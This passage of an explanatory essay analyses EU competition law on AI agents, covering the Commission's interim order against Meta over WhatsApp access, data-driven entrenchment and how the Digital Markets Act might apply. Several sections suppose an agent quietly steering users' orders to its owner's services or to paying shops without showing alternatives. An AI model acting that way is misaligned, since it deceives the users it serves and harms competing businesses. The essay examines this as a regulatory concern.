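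On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that the Commission needs to show an infringement only "at first sight", along with an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission found that Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer communication apps in Europe since at least January 2023, and that it had apparently refused access to infrastructure it had developed for third parties and previously opened to them.

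Meta's earlier openness made the case easier to bring. EU competition law normally requires a firm to share something it has kept for itself only if rivals cannot do without it. Bostoen and Krämer explain that, since the Court of Justice's 2025 Android Auto judgment, a less demanding test applies to platforms built for others to use. That test may help the start-ups on WhatsApp, but it also gives future messaging services a reason never to admit outside assistants.

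Meta objected that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product for which many European businesses pay, calling this "regulatory overreach" in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The objection has some force for OpenAI, which can reach a huge audience through its own app, but much less for a small assistant that depends on WhatsApp to find users. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

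The Commission acted before completing its investigation mainly for the sake of speed. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, argued that the market might otherwise tip before the Commission reached a decision. The order came about six months after the investigation opened, far sooner than the decision in Google Shopping. But the Commission rarely imposes interim measures. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that it had last done so in 2019 and would do so again in similar circumstances.

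The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and public reports show no judgment yet. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it, as it did with the interim measures that the Commission imposed in 2001 on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. The Meta case confirms that a large platform will shut out rival assistants when it has its own to promote, but whether this is legal is still undecided.

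### Agents that favour their owner's services

Once many people rely on an agent, it can also harm competition by steering them to its developer's other services. Suppose a user asks for a Margherita pizza. The agent could order through DoorDash or directly from Domino's website, but if its developer owned a delivery service, it could send the order there instead. Bostoen and Krämer expect agents to take over low-stakes decisions like this one before more important ones.

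Scholars had the same fear about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and it did not come true. Bostoen and Krämer think the fear is more realistic for agents, which can do much more, and that search engines are the better comparison. As in the Google Shopping case, the outcome would depend on whether the agent is an important source of customers for the businesses it passes over, and whether they could replace those customers.

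Few online shops could prove that at present. The Autorité de la concurrence estimates that AI agents account for under 5% of traffic to shopping websites. It says the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030, which would make a case much easier. But this is a projection, and although French users can ask an agent to recommend products, they may not yet be able to complete the purchase through it.

If agents do become that important, their self-preferencing will be hard to detect. When Google puts its own service at the top of a page, users can see it and scroll past, but an agent may compare the options and choose one without showing the user any of them. Few people will ask why it picked a particular shop. Developers have the strongest incentive to steer users when the agent is free, because they have to earn money from someone else, perhaps from the businesses to which the agent sends customers.

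This opacity is also a problem for authorities. The OECD warns that opacity can make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and cites the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who suggest that authorities might need a right to audit AI systems after the fact. An authority could also send an agent the same request thousands of times and record which shops it chooses. Personalisation would complicate this test, because an agent may have good reasons to choose different shops for different people.

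A biased agent should lose users to a better one, so the theory also requires something that keeps them from leaving. Bostoen and Krämer suggest that app developers may adapt their products to only a few popular agents, making the others less useful. They also suggest that an agent may have learned so much about its user over the years that starting again with another would be a nuisance. A company could then have power over its own users even in a market with many agents.

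### Does user data entrench the leading agents?

Bostoen and Krämer go further and argue that what an agent learns from some users makes it better for everyone. Schrepel and Pentland had seen this feedback loop in general-purpose chatbots, and it is one of Bostoen and Krämer's main reasons for thinking the market may become concentrated.

According to Bostoen and Krämer, Hagiu and Wright argue that the feedback loop is weak in generative AI because developers train a model in advance and it does not learn from what users type. Bostoen and Krämer reply that this argument applies less well to agents and newer chatbots, which remember their users and which developers increasingly improve through reinforcement learning. In this process, a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The rewards often come from a second model, which developers train on human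 judgments to score the first model's responses. Bostoen and Krämer argue that more user feedback makes the second model more accurate and the agent better.

The argument has weaknesses. They concede in a footnote that additional data probably helps less once a dataset is large enough, so a company with 50 million users may learn almost as much as one with 500 million. Human judgments also don't have to come from a product's users. The experiment they cite for the technique used paid raters, and a start-up with enough money could hire them too.

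Their choice of evidence is also awkward. They cite OpenAI's reasoning models as proof of what reinforcement learning can do, but this kind of training relies heavily on rewards that a computer can check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code to see if it passes its tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used such rewards for much of the training of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and the method has since become standard. It requires no user feedback, so a company with few customers can use it to catch up in mathematics and programming.

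Automatic checks are less useful for the sweater. A program can confirm that the agent ordered the right size and that the payment went through, but only the buyer knows whether they like it. Bostoen and Krämer's argument is much stronger for such personal tasks. The French authority also found that large integrated companies have usage data that competitors "cannot reasonably replicate". But much of the useful information concerns one person's tastes, so it improves the agent for that person without necessarily improving it for anyone else.

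Memory is therefore a more convincing source of market power than learning across users. It protects whichever agent a person already has, including a small company's, so a newcomer's best chance is with people who have not yet settled on one. The Autorité de la concurrence likewise warned that stored histories make switching costly and difficult, and urged companies to let users move between agents without losing significant information. Conversations and saved preferences are fairly easy to copy, but Bostoen and Krämer doubt that it would be feasible or sensible to transfer to a competitor the changes a developer has made to the model itself to suit a user.

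## From 2025: which competition tools fit, and what the Digital Markets Act leaves out

Bostoen and Krämer would turn to the DMA before any other law, mainly because it is quicker to enforce. They would use it to keep phone makers from shutting out rival agents and to keep a powerful agent from steering its users. In July 2025 they found the Act "surprisingly ready" for AI agents, although lawmakers had adopted it shortly before ChatGPT appeared. According to the University of Passau's *New Publication*, they came to the same conclusion in a later version, *How Future-Proof is the DMA?*, in the Journal of Competition Law & Economics.

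### Which kind of service is an AI agent?

The DMA can help a rival agent by imposing duties on a gatekeeper it depends on, such as Apple or Google. To impose duties on the agent's developer, the Commission must classify the agent as one of the ten core platform services. Bostoen and Krämer rule out social networks, video sharing, messaging and advertising. They also rule out online intermediation services, because these have contracts with the businesses that sell through them, and an agent looking for a sweater usually has no contract with the shop. Cloud services don't fit either, because agents use them but do not provide them.

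The search engine category is a closer fit. The definition covers a service that searches "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results in any format. An agent told to buy the cheapest tickets for Shania Twain's next concert searches the web and returns a ticket, which fits the definition, if awkwardly. But many requests involve no search, and it may be more accurate to say that an agent uses a search engine than that it is one. The same goes for web browsers, which early agents relied on heavily. Bostoen and Krämer expect both distinctions to blur.

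An operating system controls the basic functions of a device and lets applications run on it. Agents don't do this yet. Apple's AI can use functions inside an app, but the app still runs on iOS. If agents take over control of the device, this category could fit them too.

The remaining category, virtual assistants, almost exactly describes an agent that orders a sweater. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions", in forms ranging from speech to gestures, and on that basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices.

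A company that wanted to avoid designation could reply that lawmakers had voice assistants in mind, not AI agents. The Commission's original proposal did not include virtual assistants. Parliament took them up while the Commission was studying voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and the institutions settled the wording in closed negotiations. Bostoen and Krämer accept that Alexa influenced the text, but they argue that a legislative history nobody can read should not outweigh a broad definition. CERRE was more guarded in its summary of their November 2024 paper, saying that EU digital laws were not designed for AI agents, though certain provisions could apply. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, still thought it "by no means certain" that the DMA covers them.

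The choice of category matters because it determines the duties. Bostoen and Krämer assume that a service can belong to only one. TikTok could have passed for either a video platform or a social network, and neither the Commission nor its owner explored a double designation. On their reading, an agent's developer would have these duties in each category:

| Duty | Virtual assistant | Search engine | Browser | Operating system |
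|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change defaults that favour the owner's services | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give others equal interoperability | In part | No | No | Yes |
| No self-preferencing in ranking | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Arguably |
| Let users move their data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share search data with rivals | No | Yes | No | No |
| Offer businesses fair access terms | No | Yes | No | No |

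### Would ChatGPT qualify?

ChatGPT easily passes the size tests. Amazon's $50 billion investment for about 5% of OpenAI implies a value far above the €75 billion threshold, and ChatGPT is available throughout the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone, compared with a threshold of 45 million (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

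The three-year requirement is less certain, because 2023 may not count. ChatGPT's reported 100 million weekly users that year were worldwide. If fewer than 45 million people in the EU used it in a typical month of 2023, the three years would run from 2024 to 2026, and OpenAI would not meet the requirement until early 2027.

The hardest part is counting business users, of which ChatGPT needs 10,000 a year in the EU. For virtual assistants, an annex to the DMA counts developers who offer an application for the assistant or make an existing one accessible through it. A shop does neither when an agent visits its website on its own. Bostoen and Krämer suggest counting every business that the agent calls on, much as the DMA counts every business whose website a search engine indexes. They admit that this requires "a bit of a leap". OpenAI has since introduced "apps in ChatGPT", which let people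 browse and buy products inside the chatbot, as described in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank. The developers of those apps should count even on the narrow reading, so ChatGPT could reach 10,000 without the broader one if there are enough of them.

The Commission has not designated ChatGPT under the DMA, as far as public reports show. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a separate law that requires risk assessments, independent audits and transparency. That decision covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information (Stan, 2026, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*).

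The decision doesn't bind the Commission under the DMA, but both laws define a search engine by its ability to search "in principle, all websites". Treating ChatGPT as a search engine would also make business users easier to count. This is the easiest designation to defend, but it may not be the most useful, because OpenAI would escape the duties on defaults and interoperability (see the table), which Bostoen and Krämer consider important for agents.

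### The duties that matter most

The equal interoperability rule in Article 6(7) helps rival agents the most today. It requires Apple, Google and Microsoft to give other companies free access to the same operating system and device features as their own services, subject to necessary and proportionate security measures. A rival agent could then use the camera or listen for a spoken command on the same terms as the phone maker's agent, whether or not the Commission has designated that agent.

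The duty's weakness is that it depends on the gatekeeper having its own service as a benchmark. Bostoen and Krämer think it still applies where Apple offers AI features in partnership with OpenAI. It probably does not apply if the owner of an operating system pre-installs an agent that another company provides entirely, perhaps in return for a share of revenue. Such a deal could shut out other agents just as effectively.

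The Commission has begun to use this duty for AI. According to its *DMA Review*, it opened two proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google's parent, Alphabet, must comply with the DMA. One is meant to give other companies' AI services the same access to Android as Google's own, such as Gemini. This supports Bostoen and Krämer's view that the Commission could protect rival agents through existing designations, without new legislation.

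Article 6(3) requires that users be able to uninstall a pre-installed agent unless it is essential to the operating system and no other company could offer it separately. The more deeply a phone maker builds its agent into the system, the more easily it can argue that the agent is essential. A stronger rule requires a choice screen, on which users pick from competing services, but only if the company is a gatekeeper for both the operating system and the assistant. Apple already shows iPhone users a choice of browsers but not of search engines, because the default search engine belongs to Google. It could avoid a choice screen for agents in the same way, by using another company's agent as the default.

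Choice screens have a mixed record, though the Commission credits them with helping small browsers and search engines such as Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gain users. Bostoen and Krämer think choice screens may work better for AI agents, since fewer people have a settled favourite.

The remaining two duties concern what an agent's owner may do once the Commission has designated the agent itself. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies. The DMA's definition of ranking expressly includes virtual assistants and applies even if the user sees only one result. An agent that sends every pizza order to its owner's delivery service would therefore be covered. A breach would be hard to prove, however, because explanations of how a neural network reached a decision are too general to show whether it treated all the restaurants fairly.

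Article 6(9) lets users transfer their data to another service, continuously and in real time. Bostoen and Krämer would include the agent's replies as well as the user's prompts, so that people could move whole conversations. That would make switching easier, but it would also help competitors with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output and avoids much of the expense of developing the original. Gatekeepers have also interpreted "real-time and continuous" in their own favour, offering one download a day for a limited period.

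### Four recommendations and the Commission's response

Bostoen and Krämer first recommend clarifying the definition of virtual assistants, because it depends on a request from the user and future agents may act on needs the user never expressed. Changing that definition would require legislation. The Commission could correct the definition of business users much more easily through a delegated act, which updates technical parts of a law without reopening the whole law.

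In its first review of the DMA, announced on 28 April 2026 in *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026), the Commission proposed no revision, so the criteria for designating gatekeepers stay the same. It said it would assess whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants, the category Bostoen and Krämer preferred. But it did not settle how to count business users, which could decide whether a designation survives a challenge in court.

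Google must share anonymised data about users' searches and clicks with other search engines on fair terms. Bostoen and Krämer's second recommendation would require designated assistants to share similar data. The second Alphabet proceeding concerns giving chatbots that offer search access to Google's search data, but it would not open up the data that assistants collect. The case for this recommendation is weaker than for the others. Competitors complain that Google's datasets leave out most of the useful information, and conversations with an agent would be even harder to anonymise. Pooled data from strangers may also do little to help an agent with more personal tasks.

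The third recommendation is to stop gatekeepers from forcing businesses to connect their apps to the gatekeeper's assistant. Article 5(7) already prohibits this kind of requirement for payment services, identification services and browser engines. Without the change, the owner of an operating system could require every app to work with its agent, while rival agents would have to negotiate with each developer. The ban would remove that advantage, but it would not give rivals access to the apps. It might also make the leading agents less useful to people who like them. The Commission did not announce this change in its review.

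The fourth, which the authors raise only as a possibility, is to extend the duty to offer fair access terms to cloud services. The duty now covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so even a designated cloud company could discriminate against an AI developer without breaching the DMA.

In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and Microsoft's Azure. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act although they fall short of the numerical thresholds, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported. Part of its reasoning was that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships are decisive in how businesses choose a cloud provider, according to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *欧盟委员会初步认定AWS及Azure应被列为《数字市场法》守门人，亚马逊、微软面临更严格审查*.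 In October, Dobler (2026) reported in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären* that the Commission planned to designate both in November.

Designation would not by itself require fair access terms. But in a third cloud investigation, the Commission is examining whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in the sector, and this could lead to the change Bostoen and Krämer suggested. The cloud cases also matter for agents because they show that the Commission is willing to designate companies that miss the thresholds. In 2025, Bostoen and Krämer could point to only one earlier example, Apple's operating system for the iPad. They thought it would be "a tall order" to show that an agent was entrenched while the market was still so contested.

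### What is left to abuse of dominance

Foundation models, chips and training data fall outside the DMA, so a chip maker could design its chips to run one company's models better than another's. The owner of an operating system could allow only agents that use its own on-device model, and Bostoen and Krämer believe the DMA would not prohibit this either.

The DMA can also leave a gap for a service it covers. WhatsApp is already subject to the Act as a messaging service, but the duty to give agents equal access applies to operating systems and virtual assistants. The Commission used Article 102 to get rival assistants back onto WhatsApp, in the first major European case about the exclusion of agents. Bostoen and Krämer had found "no significant gaps" in the DMA's scope for dealing with such exclusion, because they expected it to come from operating systems.

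The strict test for refusals to share under Article 102 is indispensability. A competitor must have no actual or potential substitute for what is withheld, and the refusal must eliminate all competition from that competitor. If Google refused to license YouTube videos to another developer for training, the developer would have to show that no other data could replace them. That would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models without owning a video platform.

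The easier test for platforms built for others to use comes from the 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's software for car dashboards. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app for charging electric cars. Under this test, harmful effects on competition can be enough to make such a refusal unlawful.

A model that its developer sells through an API is arguably open to others in the same sense. If so, a start-up that lost access could rely on the easier test, but it would still have to prove that the developer was dominant. It would probably fail, because several companies offer models of similar quality. For now it could switch to one of those, so the gap does limited harm. The harm would be greater if only one or two developers remained, and an authority would then face the slow process that the DMA was supposed to avoid.

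### Is the DMA too rigid for AI agents?

ICLE argues that the DMA's design is a bigger problem than its few missing categories. Competition law is slow, but its broad standards can adapt, whereas the DMA's duties are detailed and nearly all come from past cases against particular companies. Lawmakers had in mind a firm that sells its own products on a platform it runs. An AI developer might control access to customers but sell nothing else, in which case a ban on favouring its own products would achieve little.

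An agent that sends its users to whichever shop pays the most would be an example. Article 6(5) also requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking, which might cover paid steering, but Bostoen and Krämer consider this requirement very hard to enforce against a neural network. They acknowledge a similar problem with the ban on tying in Article 5(8). It covers only services that are already gatekeepers or have enough users to qualify, so it would not stop a company from using an established service to launch a new agent.

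ICLE's objection is much less convincing for the danger that Bostoen and Krämer consider most urgent. Apple and Google run platforms and offer their own AI services on them, as the lawmakers imagined, and ICLE agrees that existing rules can deal with AI built into services the Commission has already designated. ICLE wants a separate framework for the newcomers but doesn't say what the rules would be. It also concedes that the DMA's logic of acting before a position becomes entrenched supports extending the DMA to newcomers.

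Bostoen and Krämer propose two steps to address the problem of rigidity. The Commission should first correct the definition of business users, then interpret the existing category of virtual assistant to include agents once they are important and entrenched enough. Legislation can follow when agents have become more autonomous and lawmakers can see what they are regulating. Reinterpreting the category makes the law effective sooner, while legislation would give companies and investors more certainty. Legislation would also give AI regulation the political legitimacy it lacks while it relies on a definition written with Alexa in mind.

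The order is sensible, but the first step could take longer than they suggest. A company that disputed its designation could ask the EU courts to decide whether an agent is a virtual assistant and what counts as a business user, and developers would meanwhile have to plan without knowing the answers. The second step is not close either, because the Commission does not have to review the DMA again until 2029, although it can propose changes before then.
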